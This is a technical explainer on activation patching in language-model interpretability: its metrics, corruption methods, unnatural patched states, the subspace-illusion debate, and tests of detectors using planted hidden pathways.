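# How accurately activation patching measures causes inside neural networks

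## What activation patching measures and what accuracy means

Activation patching is an experimental method for finding which internal parts of a neural network are responsible for a given output. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves some of the intermediate numbers it computes, then runs it on a second input, overwrites the corresponding numbers with the saved ones, and records how the output changes. If the output moves towards what the first input produced, the overwritten part carried information that affects the output. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside trained networks. Most of its users study language models, looking for example for where a model recalls a fact, or for the few components that produce the right name at the end of a sentence.

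Each patch yields a number, which researchers interpret as the causal contribution of the patched part. It is hard to determine whether this interpretation is accurate, partly because people use "accurate" to mean three different things.

### The parts of a transformer

Most patching experiments use transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each token becomes a vector, and each layer in turn adds to that vector. The running total at a token position is called the residual stream.

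Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and each layer has several of them side by side; GPT-2 small, a favourite test subject because it is old and cheap to run, has 144 heads in 12 layers. An MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) is a small network of its own that works on one position at a time, and its individual units are neurons. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the sum like this, with h for the residual stream at position i after layer l, a for the attention output and m for the MLP output:

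h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit is d higher than another's, that token is e^d times as probable.

An activation is the vector that some part of the network computes for one input at one position. A component is any part that a researcher can patch, from a layer's whole residual stream down to a single neuron.

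### Three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the standard procedure with two prompts about landmarks.

1. In the clean run, the network processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. The expected continuation is "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, the network processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output, which should favour "Rome".
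3. In the patched run, the network processes "The Colosseum is in" once more. When the computation reaches the chosen component, the researcher replaces the activation there with the one from the clean run, and the network carries on.

The patch doesn't change the weights or anything the network computes before it. In later layers, it can affect only the patched position and the positions after it, because each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens. Otherwise the researcher has to decide which positions correspond, and a wrong guess means copying an activation into a place where it makes no sense.

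In their browser tool for patching, Lincroft and colleagues copied the residual stream at "Tower" after layer 20 into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The top prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

A flipped prediction is vivid, but it is a crude measurement, since most components shift the output without flipping anything. So researchers usually score a patch on a continuous scale. A common choice is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", which ignores anything that raises or lowers both cities together. Suppose (the figures are invented) that it is +4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and +2.2 in the patched run. In terms of probability, the network favours Paris over Rome by a factor of about 55 in the clean run, favours Rome by a factor of about 20 in the corrupted run, and favours Paris by a factor of about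 9 after the patch. Normalised recovery is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.2 − (−3)) / (4 − (−3)) = 5.2 / 7 ≈ 0.74

A recovery of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it brought the clean logit difference back completely.

A patch can look partly successful on this scale even if it supplies no information about Paris. Suppose a patch removes all trace of which landmark the prompt mentions and puts nothing in its place. If Paris and Rome then get equal scores, the logit difference is 0 and recovery is 3/7, or 0.43. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about this kind of false positive and recommend checking the scores of the individual answers as well as their difference.

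Recovery can also rise above 1 if a patch overshoots the clean behaviour, or fall below 0 if it pushes the network further the wrong way, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. When the clean and corrupted outputs are nearly the same, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio becomes very large. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), which scores patches with a ratio of this form, excludes every case with a gap of 0.05 or less.

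Recovery scores from different patches can add up to more than 1. The residual stream after layer 20 still contains most of what was in it after layer 19, so patches at the two layers could each score 0.74. "This layer accounts for 74% of the behaviour" is therefore a bad paraphrase of a score of 0.74.

### Denoising and noising

Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run, as in the landmark example. In noising, the researcher instead runs the network on "The Eiffel Tower is in", inserts an activation from the Colosseum run, and measures how far the logit difference falls from +4. The source input is the one that supplies the copied activation, and the recipient input is the one whose run receives it. The clean prompt is the source in denoising and the recipient in noising.

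According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can disagree about the same component because its contribution may depend on the state of the other components.

In symbols, let Y(x, m) be the output score when the network processes input x and the component takes the value m. Let a be the clean input and a′ the corrupted one, and let M(a) and M(a′) be the values that the component takes on each. Then

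- denoising measures Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′)), which is 5.2 in the example;
- noising measures Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)).

Both are indirect effects, meaning changes in the output that pass through one component when only that component takes its value from another input. Papers differ in the names and signs they give these effects, so comparing figures across papers requires checking the definitions first. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect and the noising effect the natural indirect effect. They note that the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced the phrase "natural indirect effect" in 2001, used it for the denoising effect. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, also study noising but subtract the clean score from the patched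 one, so a component that supports the right answer gets a negative number.

The prompt pair matters at least as much as the direction. Patching can only find components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with variations on the Colosseum prompt. Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates activations that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation locates activations that deal with the language of the prompt. Pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" locates activations that select the attribute to recall. A component that does the same work on both prompts gets a score near zero, even if the network depends on it heavily. For example, patching between two landmarks won't find a component that only establishes that the answer should be a place.

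### Where the method came from

The idea behind activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that splits a treatment's effect into the routes by which it acts. In Pearl's example, a drug has a side effect that leads patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease, so the drug acts both directly and through the aspirin. Measuring the aspirin route alone would require withholding the drug from a patient and giving them exactly the aspirin they would have taken with the drug. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but it is easy to run a neural network twice and copy a vector from one run into the other.

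In 2020 Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied the scheme to GPT-2 in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, with a neuron or an attention head as the mediator. They used prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" as the next word by the probability of "she". In their worked example, changing "nurse" to "man" raised this ratio from about 0.14 to about 13.1. They defined the total effect of the edit as the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only the chosen component to the value it had with "man". They found that much of the effect came from a fairly small proportion of the neurons and heads, and that the important heads were mostly in the middle layers.

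An earlier version of that work, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, appeared in April 2020. In the same month, Geiger, Richardson and Potts described the same operation in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, calling it an "interchange intervention". Their aim was different. They wanted to test whether the language model BERT follows a specific algorithm for deciding whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. The algorithm works out which of the two words is more general, then reverses the answer if the sentence contains "not". If BERT stores the relation between the words at some location, swapping the vectors there between two examples should change its answer exactly when the relations differ. They made about 7 million swaps at one promising location, one for every pair of examples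 in a dataset of 2,678. BERT matched the algorithm on four subsets of the examples. The largest had only 98 examples, a small part of the dataset, but they calculated that random effects would be extremely unlikely to produce subsets of even 20.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a cleaner toy example. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that a certain location holds the sum of the first two. We run the network on 1, 2, 3, but replace the vector at that location with the one it held on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 12 is much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than just any change in the output.

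Meng and colleagues then used patching to look for factual knowledge in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and called their version causal tracing. They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject's name ("The Space Needle", say) rather than writing a second prompt, and then restored one clean state at a time. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise cut the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, a little under half the loss. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

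### Three meanings of "accurate"

Vig and colleagues used patching to measure the size of an effect, averaged over many prompts, whereas Geiger and colleagues used it to learn how a network reaches its answer. A patching result can be accurate for one of these purposes and useless for the other. The shortcuts researchers now take on large models raise a further problem.

A single patch on a single pair of prompts has essentially no measurement error, because if the recovery for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum is 0.74, repeating the patch gives 0.74 again. But researchers usually want to know whether a component matters for landmarks in general. That depends on the average over many possible pairs, of which they have tried only a few. Méloux and colleagues define a component's importance as the expected value of its patching score over a distribution of clean and corrupted inputs, so the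 mean over any actual dataset is an estimate with a sampling error.

Researchers can assess this by checking how much scores vary across pairs and whether the mean stays about the same when they resample the data or draw new prompts. Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for the connections between components in GPT-2 small, one input at a time, and found that the standard deviation was often close to half the mean. With that much variation, 100 independent pairs would give a standard error of about 5% of the mean. That is precise enough to distinguish an important connection from a negligible one, but not to reliably rank two connections of similar strength. Choosing or corrupting the prompts differently can also change the mean itself.

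A separate question is whether an estimate that takes less computation agrees with the exact patch. Exact patching needs a new run for every component and every pair of prompts. Zhang and Nanda needed 72,000 patched runs to patch every attention head in GPT-2 small over 500 prompts. That was for one task and one choice of corruption on a tiny model, without treating token positions separately. Researchers who study larger models, or the connections between components, often use attribution patching instead. It multiplies the gradient of the output score with respect to an activation by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. This estimates the effects of many patches at once, but in effect assumes that the network responds linearly to each patch.

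Gradient-based scores are unusual in having a correct answer to compare against, which anyone can get by running the exact patches for a sample of components. In the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, the standard deviation of the gradient-based scores often exceeded their mean, while that of the exact scores was about half their mean. Doubling the relative spread means averaging over four times as many pairs for the same relative precision, which is inconvenient but feasible. The gradient-based scores also tended to be smaller on average than the exact ones, which is a more serious problem because more data doesn't correct it.

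The remaining question is whether the effect reveals the mechanism that the network normally uses. Neither more prompts nor exact patches can settle this, because even an exact patch may put the network in a state that no ordinary input produces, such as one with an Eiffel Tower vector in the middle of a Colosseum computation. The output might then change by a route that plays no part in normal operation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that altered states often leave the network's natural range, across a wide variety of intervention methods. Sometimes this is harmless because later layers ignore the unnatural part, but in other cases it is not.

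In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test whether the two cases can be told apart. The pathways stay inactive on every ordinary prompt in their benchmark but can activate when an intervention pushes the network into an unusual state. Because the researchers could switch the pathways off, they knew which interventions had succeeded for the wrong reason. Distance from natural states, the obvious warning sign, failed to identify these interventions on a task about gendered pronouns. Two standard measures of that distance did worse than guessing in all four models, because the successes that ran through planted pathways tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine successes were.

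That experiment proves that the problem can occur, but it is weaker evidence of how common the problem is. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of the successful interventions that Liu and Chen examined relied on neurons operating outside their usual range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on a grammar task did. But those interventions came from an optimiser that searched for a direction to swap, not from simply copying an activation, and Liu and Chen had barred the optimiser from the directions they expected to carry the real signal. The results are fairly reassuring for plain copying, although the test is unreliable when every neuron stays in its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

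Evidence about mechanism can come from an exact prediction, like the 12 in the addition example, or from a follow-up intervention on the supposed route. Meng and colleagues froze the MLP outputs at the subject token at their corrupted values and restored earlier states again. The lowest layers lost their effect, while freezing attention in the same way produced no such pattern, which supports the view that the information passes through the MLP blocks. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls for several results that agree: patching restores the behaviour, removing the component destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and these results hold on new examples. Researchers can also test their methods on networks whose mechanism they already know. They are still working out how much a patch at a single place can establish; *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) compares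 the evidence from patching two attention outputs separately and jointly.

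## The source input and abnormal activations

Patching can find only the components that handle the difference between the source input and the recipient input, so choosing a source input means choosing what to test. A task called indirect object identification shows how much depends on this choice. The network reads a prompt that opens with Mary and John going to a store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". It should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. A researcher can corrupt this prompt in several ways:

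- Changing the second "John" to "Mary" leaves the opening clause alone but reverses which name appears twice. Patching then traces information about the repetition.
- Changing "Mary" and the first "John" to two unrelated names replaces the names that the network has to choose between. Patching then traces mainly the names themselves, although the repetition has gone too.
- Changing all three to unrelated names, such as "Alice", "Bob" and "Carol", removes both kinds of information at once.

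Zhang and Nanda tried all three on GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had already mapped much of the mechanism for this task, including three "name mover" heads that copy the answer to the end of the sentence. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the repeated name, they found at most one of the three heads, whichever score they used. When they changed the two names in the opening clause, they found all three with almost every variant of the method. Someone who had run only the first experiment might have concluded that two of the heads didn't matter.

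Replacing the whole sentence with an unrelated one changes the topic, grammar and vocabulary as well as the names. A large effect then shows only that the component carries some information about the sentence, which is weak evidence that it handles names.

### Noise, zeros and matched tokens

One common way to corrupt the prompt is to add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of its key tokens, the vectors that represent those tokens before the first layer. Zhang and Nanda, following Meng and colleagues, scaled the noise to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. Noise is convenient because it needs no second prompt and works on subjects of any length. But it doesn't point to any particular wrong answer, and the network wasn't trained on such vectors.

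Matched token replacement swaps the key tokens for similar ones of the same length, as with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. The corrupted prompt is then an ordinary sentence with its own answer. However, someone has to write or find the pairs, and the replacement does not change whatever the two subjects have in common.

The other two methods act on the component directly, by setting its activation to zero or replacing it with the value from another input. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 5 and 6, and later layers depend on it being roughly that large. Setting it to 0 removes the variation between inputs, but it also removes the constant 5, which may do much more damage. A value from another input stays between 5 and 6, so it changes only the part that varies. But if the researcher picks the other input at random, the effect depends on every difference between the two inputs.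 Some researchers attempt a compromise between the two methods by using the mean value or one chosen by an optimiser.

In 2023 it was unclear how much these choices mattered, because papers tended to make different ones. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with matched replacement on the same patches. For factual recall they used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts, using each prompt in turn as the clean one. They restored the MLP activations of five neighbouring layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, much as Meng and colleagues had reported, but the peak hardly stood out with matched replacement. Across windows of different sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with matched replacement.

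Abnormal activations may not explain the whole gap. Noise destroys all information about the subject, including the fact that it is a landmark, while swapping one landmark for another preserves that fact. The MLP layers therefore have more to restore in the noisy run, and some of the extra effect could be a real contribution from those layers that the matched pair can't measure.

Which method gave the sharper peak also varied by task. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, matched replacement gave a peak up to four times as sharp, but on multiplication the two methods nearly agreed.

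Zhang and Nanda also compared lists of important attention heads in GPT-2 small, counting a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean. On indirect object identification, over 500 prompts and with probability as the score, matched replacement detected three of the four heads that suppress the repeated name and neither of the two that detect the duplicate. Noise detected two of the suppressing heads and one of the duplicate-detecting heads. Another task used sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", where the next number should be above 45. With logit difference as the score, matched replacement detected four heads that earlier work had identified with more elaborate methods. Noise detected only two of those four, and it marked as harmful three other heads that matched replacement didn't detect.

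Their best evidence that noise disrupts the network comes from the name movers. On clean prompts, these three heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Swapping the repeated name kept this pattern but exchanged the roles of the two names. With noise, the heads split their attention, 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean output of the heads that feed the name movers. This fully recovered the logit difference after matched replacement (1.04), but recovered only 0.49 of it after noise.

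They called this evidence tentative and didn't claim that results from noise are illusory. They recommended using matched replacement where possible, and noise only when no suitable pair exists.

### States that no input produces

Matched prompts don't fully remove the problem, because a patched run still mixes activations from two runs. If a researcher copies the whole residual stream at one position, a real input produced the copied vector, though the activations around it come from a different input. Copying only part of a vector, such as a few neurons or a single direction, is riskier because the combined vector may be one that no real input would produce. Similarly, combining one person's height with another person's weight can describe somebody who couldn't exist, even though both numbers are ordinary.

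In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues proved this. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. One input gives the point (r, 0) and another gives (0, r), both measured from the centre. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They showed that among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this, so patching individual neurons is always safe only if each neuron can take any of its usual values whatever values the others take. For any other convex shape, some pairs of inputs will produce an unnatural state, but the proof doesn't establish how many.

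They then tested three methods used on language models. The first adds the average difference between two groups of activations. The second rebuilds activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks them into simpler features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses an optimiser to look for directions to patch so that the model behaves as if one variable had changed. For each method, they computed the earth mover's distance between the altered and natural activations, which is roughly the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

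### A direction that succeeds for the wrong reason

An unnatural state is most misleading when it produces exactly the answer that the researcher hoped for. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network in which this happens. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values, and combines them into an output:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

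The network copies its input to its output through h₃. The first hidden value, h₁, varies with the input but is disconnected, since its output weight is 0. The second, h₂, is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is 0 for every input.

To patch along a direction v of length 1, we change the recipient activation only along v, until its component in that direction matches the source's:

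patched = recipient + (v·source − v·recipient) v

With x = 1 as the recipient input and x = 5 as the source, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching h₃ alone gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Patching h₁ alone gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Patching h₂ alone changes nothing, because h₂ is 0 for both inputs.

Now suppose we patch along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source has a component of 5/√2 in this direction and the recipient has 1/√2. The difference is 4/√2, and multiplying it by v gives (2, 2, 0). So the patched activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

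This output is the same as the one from patching h₃, even though the patched direction contains no h₃. The disconnected part supplies the difference between the inputs, and the dormant part carries it to the output. Patching h₁ and h₂ completely, instead of along their diagonal, gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1.

Real networks have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP block computes 3,072 hidden values and then compresses them into the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation (three quarters) therefore have no effect on anything later.

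Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that carries the order of the two names in the indirect object task, and tested that direction on sentences with new names and templates. They scored each patch by the percentage drop in the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A drop of more than 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average. The table compares two places in layer 8 at the last token.

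| What they patched | MLP hidden activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Nothing in the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so there they removed the part that the name mover heads ignore. The residual stream direction kept nearly all its effect, and patching the whole vector gave a consistent result. In the MLP block, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and copying the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. They could still find an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which can hardly contain anything GPT-2 learned about keeping track of names.

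Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, objected to both the test and the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main technical point is that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction fail the test. In the tiny network, the good direction is h₃, or (0, 0, 1). The output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so any change that keeps this sum the same is disconnected. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they put this shorter vector into the patching formula, the output was 1.8 instead of 5. They argued that h₃ would therefore count as an illusion by Makelov and colleagues' standard.

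This example depends on using the shorter vector without rescaling it to length 1, as the definition of a patch requires. With the rescaled vector (0, 2, 1)/√5, the output is 5 and the loss disappears, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss even larger.

Rescaling doesn't make the test work in this network, because the diagonal direction also gives 5 when rescaled. Without rescaling, the diagonal gives 2.6, which is better than the good direction's result. So neither version of the test can distinguish the two directions here. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the labels are artificial in the tiny network, since rotating its hidden layer gives the diagonal the role of h₃.

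The rest of the dispute is about real models. Wu and colleagues pointed out that the MLP direction flipped the prediction in only 4.2% of cases, and read this as a failure to find any structure. They also gave an example in which the logit difference falls by half while the probability of the right name only falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues preferred the logit difference because several components often contribute to the same task, so one of them can matter without flipping the answer by itself. They had also found misleading directions for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, but had trained each one on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues replied that such a direction may only return one memorised answer. That is a fair criticism of the factual recall experiment, but it doesn't apply to the one about names.

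The two groups disagree less about the names than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got similar results, with about 70% of predictions changing as intended in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. Like Makelov and colleagues, they concluded that the MLP block carries hardly any information about the order of the names. Both groups also expect the underlying geometry to be common, but Wu and colleagues don't think it should be called an illusion. A simple precaution when using the method is to patch the whole component as well, because a large effect from a single direction needs an explanation if patching the whole activation has no effect.

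### When an unnatural state does no harm

Some unnatural states are harmless. In the tiny network, real inputs always give h₁ and h₃ the same value, so no input produces the state (5, 0, 1). The output is still correct for h₃ = 1 because h₁ doesn't affect it. Grant and colleagues generalise this by calling a change to an activation harmless if, for every natural activation, the later layers give the same output with and without the change. They add that harm depends on the claim being tested, because a change that cancels out by the end of the network can still undermine a claim about a layer in between.

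Their example of a harmful case is a small classifier whose hidden layer has four inputs. One hidden unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs 0 if the result is negative. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit outputs 0 for all four of these activations.

The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit outputs 0.5, and that output alone makes the classifier answer A. Adding the same vector to the second class B activation also makes the classifier answer A, but through a unit that class A normally uses. A researcher who only counted successes would not distinguish the two cases.

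Such a side effect may also appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the classifier, the same patch gives the expected answer in some contexts and a third class in others. Ruling out such side effects would require testing every context, which isn't feasible.

Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by adding a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the same variable values. On a synthetic task with ten classes, training with the penalty alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. Both versions changed the answer as intended more than 99% of the time. They say a smaller distance reduces the risk but doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway.

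### Distance checks and planted pathways

If unnatural states are the problem, an obvious safeguard is to measure how unnatural each patched activation is. The usual tool is the Mahalanobis distance. For an activation a, with μ the mean of the natural activations and Σ their covariance matrix, it is

d(a) = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

This measures distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations. Moving a neuron by 1 when its standard deviation is 0.1 adds much more to the distance than moving another by 10 when its standard deviation is 10. Σ can be inverted only if there are more natural activations than dimensions, so a vector with 4,096 entries needs at least 4,097 natural activations, and many more for a stable estimate. Liu and Chen avoid this requirement by using the 200 directions with the most variance and a single extra term for the remaining directions.

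*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) builds such a check into a software library for reward models, which are networks that score a response instead of predicting the next word. The library flags patched activations that are far from natural ones, then classifies them as harmless if the patch had a small effect and harmful if it had a large one. Nadaf calls this a partial mitigation, which seems right. Successful patches also have large effects, so the rule will misclassify some of them as harmful, and it will miss misleading patches that stay close to natural activations.

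The tiny network shows that the second failure is plausible. Its natural activations all lie on the line (x, 0, x). The misleading patch, (3, 2, 1), is about 2.4 from that line, while the correct patch on h₃, (1, 0, 5), is about 2.8 from it.

Liu and Chen tested several detectors on real language models, using the pathways that they had planted. Each planted unit computes u·x − b and outputs 0 if the result is negative, where x is the input to a later MLP block and u is a fixed direction. They set b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, which keeps the unit silent until an intervention pushes x further along u. They planted 24 units at a time, in four versions:

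- new units that write directly towards an answer;
- units that drive one existing neuron;
- units that spread the same drive over 64 existing neurons;
- units that spread it over 128 neurons, with each neuron held inside its natural range, so that only the combination is unusual.

The experiments tested GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks: choosing "he" or "she", and choosing "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet". They included 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. A success counted as false if the answer flipped back when the planted units were switched off.

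Besides distances, they scored a procedure from Grant and colleagues that adds the unnatural part of a patched activation to 32 ordinary prompts and records the largest change in output. They also proposed their own test, which reruns the patched network while forcing each later neuron into its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. A stricter version first moves the later activations towards nearby natural ones.

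The table gives the range of scores across models and tasks. Each score is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | First three versions | All neurons in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
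| Procedure from Grant and colleagues | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Forcing later neurons into range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving towards natural activations, then forcing | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The Mahalanobis distance helped identify false successes on GPT-2 but did worse than guessing on Qwen2.5-7B, where false successes tended to look more typical than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while genuine successes often need a larger change. In a separate test on a small synthetic network, distance thresholds strict enough to catch 90% of the harmful cases also flagged 93–100% of the harmless ones. The procedure from Grant and colleagues flagged only 4% of the harmless cases, and forcing neurons into range flagged none.

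The new test's high scores somewhat overstate how well it works, because forcing neurons into their natural range switches off the newly added units, and Liu and Chen used almost the same procedure to decide which successes were false. The version with every neuron in range is a fairer trial, and its results varied widely. On the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, no detector was reliably better than guessing. Small differences between scores mean little, since rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card changed some scores by as much as 0.21.

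This also makes the low rates of false successes in unmodified models, which were zero when Liu and Chen copied whole activations, less reassuring. With the cutoff they used there, the test detects 80–94% of false successes from the first three versions, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stays in range.

The method used to find a patch also matters. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that already contained pathways of the first three kinds, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task ran mostly through those pathways. On the "is" or "are" task, the share was at most about 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Optimisation favours whichever pathway is easiest to find, and a high success rate doesn't show which pathway that was.

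Penalising unnatural activity in later layers helped in GPT-2, the only model on which it was tried. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied on the first three kinds of pathway fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate dropped from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't help enough when DAS was barred from the directions that carry the genuine signal. The optimiser then succeeded less often, but 92–100% of its remaining successes still ran through the planted pathways.

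## Averaging over source inputs

A patch from a single source input copies everything the component computed for that input, including details unrelated to the behaviour under study. Researchers usually deal with this by averaging over many source inputs. They either average the source activations and patch in the mean once, or patch in each source activation separately and average the effects. Papers describe both results as an average effect, but the two can be completely different.

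Let f(a) be the output score when the component takes the value a and the rest of the recipient run stays as it was. With source activations a₁ to aₙ and the recipient's own activation r, the two quantities are

- effect of the mean: f((a₁ + … + aₙ)/n) − f(r)
- mean of the effects: (f(a₁) + … + f(aₙ))/n − f(r)

If the output is a straight-line function of the component's value, the mean effect of patching in each source value separately equals the effect of patching in their mean. The two can differ if the function bends. Suppose the component feeds a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The recipient's value is 0, so the ReLU outputs 0, and the two source values are −2 and +2. Patching them in separately gives outputs of 0 and 2, so the mean effect is 1. Patching in their mean, 0, changes nothing. Adding more source inputs doesn't remove the difference, because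 it comes from the bend in the ReLU and not from sampling error.

The mean activation keeps what the source inputs have in common, while what varies between them tends to cancel out before it reaches the later layers. The mean activation over 100 landmark prompts might still carry the information that the answer is a place, but hardly anything about which place. The mean may also be a value that no input produces, such as 0 when half the inputs produce −2 and the other half produce +2.

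Averaging the effects keeps the details of each source until the researcher scores the output, so only effects of opposite sign cancel. If a component raises the logit difference by 3 for half the sources and lowers it by 3 for the other half, its mean effect is 0, even though it changes the logit difference for every source. Reporting the spread of the effects, or the mean of their absolute values, would reveal these changes.

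### Mean ablation

Ablation means replacing an activation with a value meant to remove its information. Two common forms are mean ablation, which inserts the component's mean activation over a dataset, and resample ablation, which inserts its activation on a randomly chosen input. With resample ablation, researchers average the effects over many random inputs instead of averaging the activations first.

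Unlike zero ablation, mean ablation keeps the constant part of a head's output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, defines this part as the mean over a reference dataset, so the choice of dataset determines which information the ablation removes. If the dataset consists of indirect object prompts, the mean still encodes that somebody is giving something to somebody, and the ablation removes little more than the names. Ablating with a mean over ordinary web text would also remove the information that something is being given.

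The dataset can also leak information by accident. Researchers often compute a separate mean for each token position, and if one prompt is longer than all the others, the "mean" at its last position is just the activation from that prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) avoids this by using one pooled mean for every position beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

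The effect of the replacement value varies a lot between experiments. Much of the evidence comes from circuits, which are subsets of components and connections proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for completing Python docstrings, found by inserting activations from corrupted prompts. With mean ablation instead, two of these circuits, one in Gemma-3-1B and one in Llama-3.2-3B, had an accuracy of 0.00, but one in Llama-3.2-1B still had an accuracy of 0.92.

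The choice of replacement value can also affect whether a comparison is statistically significant. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits did slightly better on the group of inputs they came from than on other groups. This advantage was significant in every model under resample ablation (p ≤ 0.028) but in none under mean ablation (p between 0.09 and 0.21), and it reversed in two models under zero ablation. The nonsignificant results under mean ablation don't prove that the advantage is absent.

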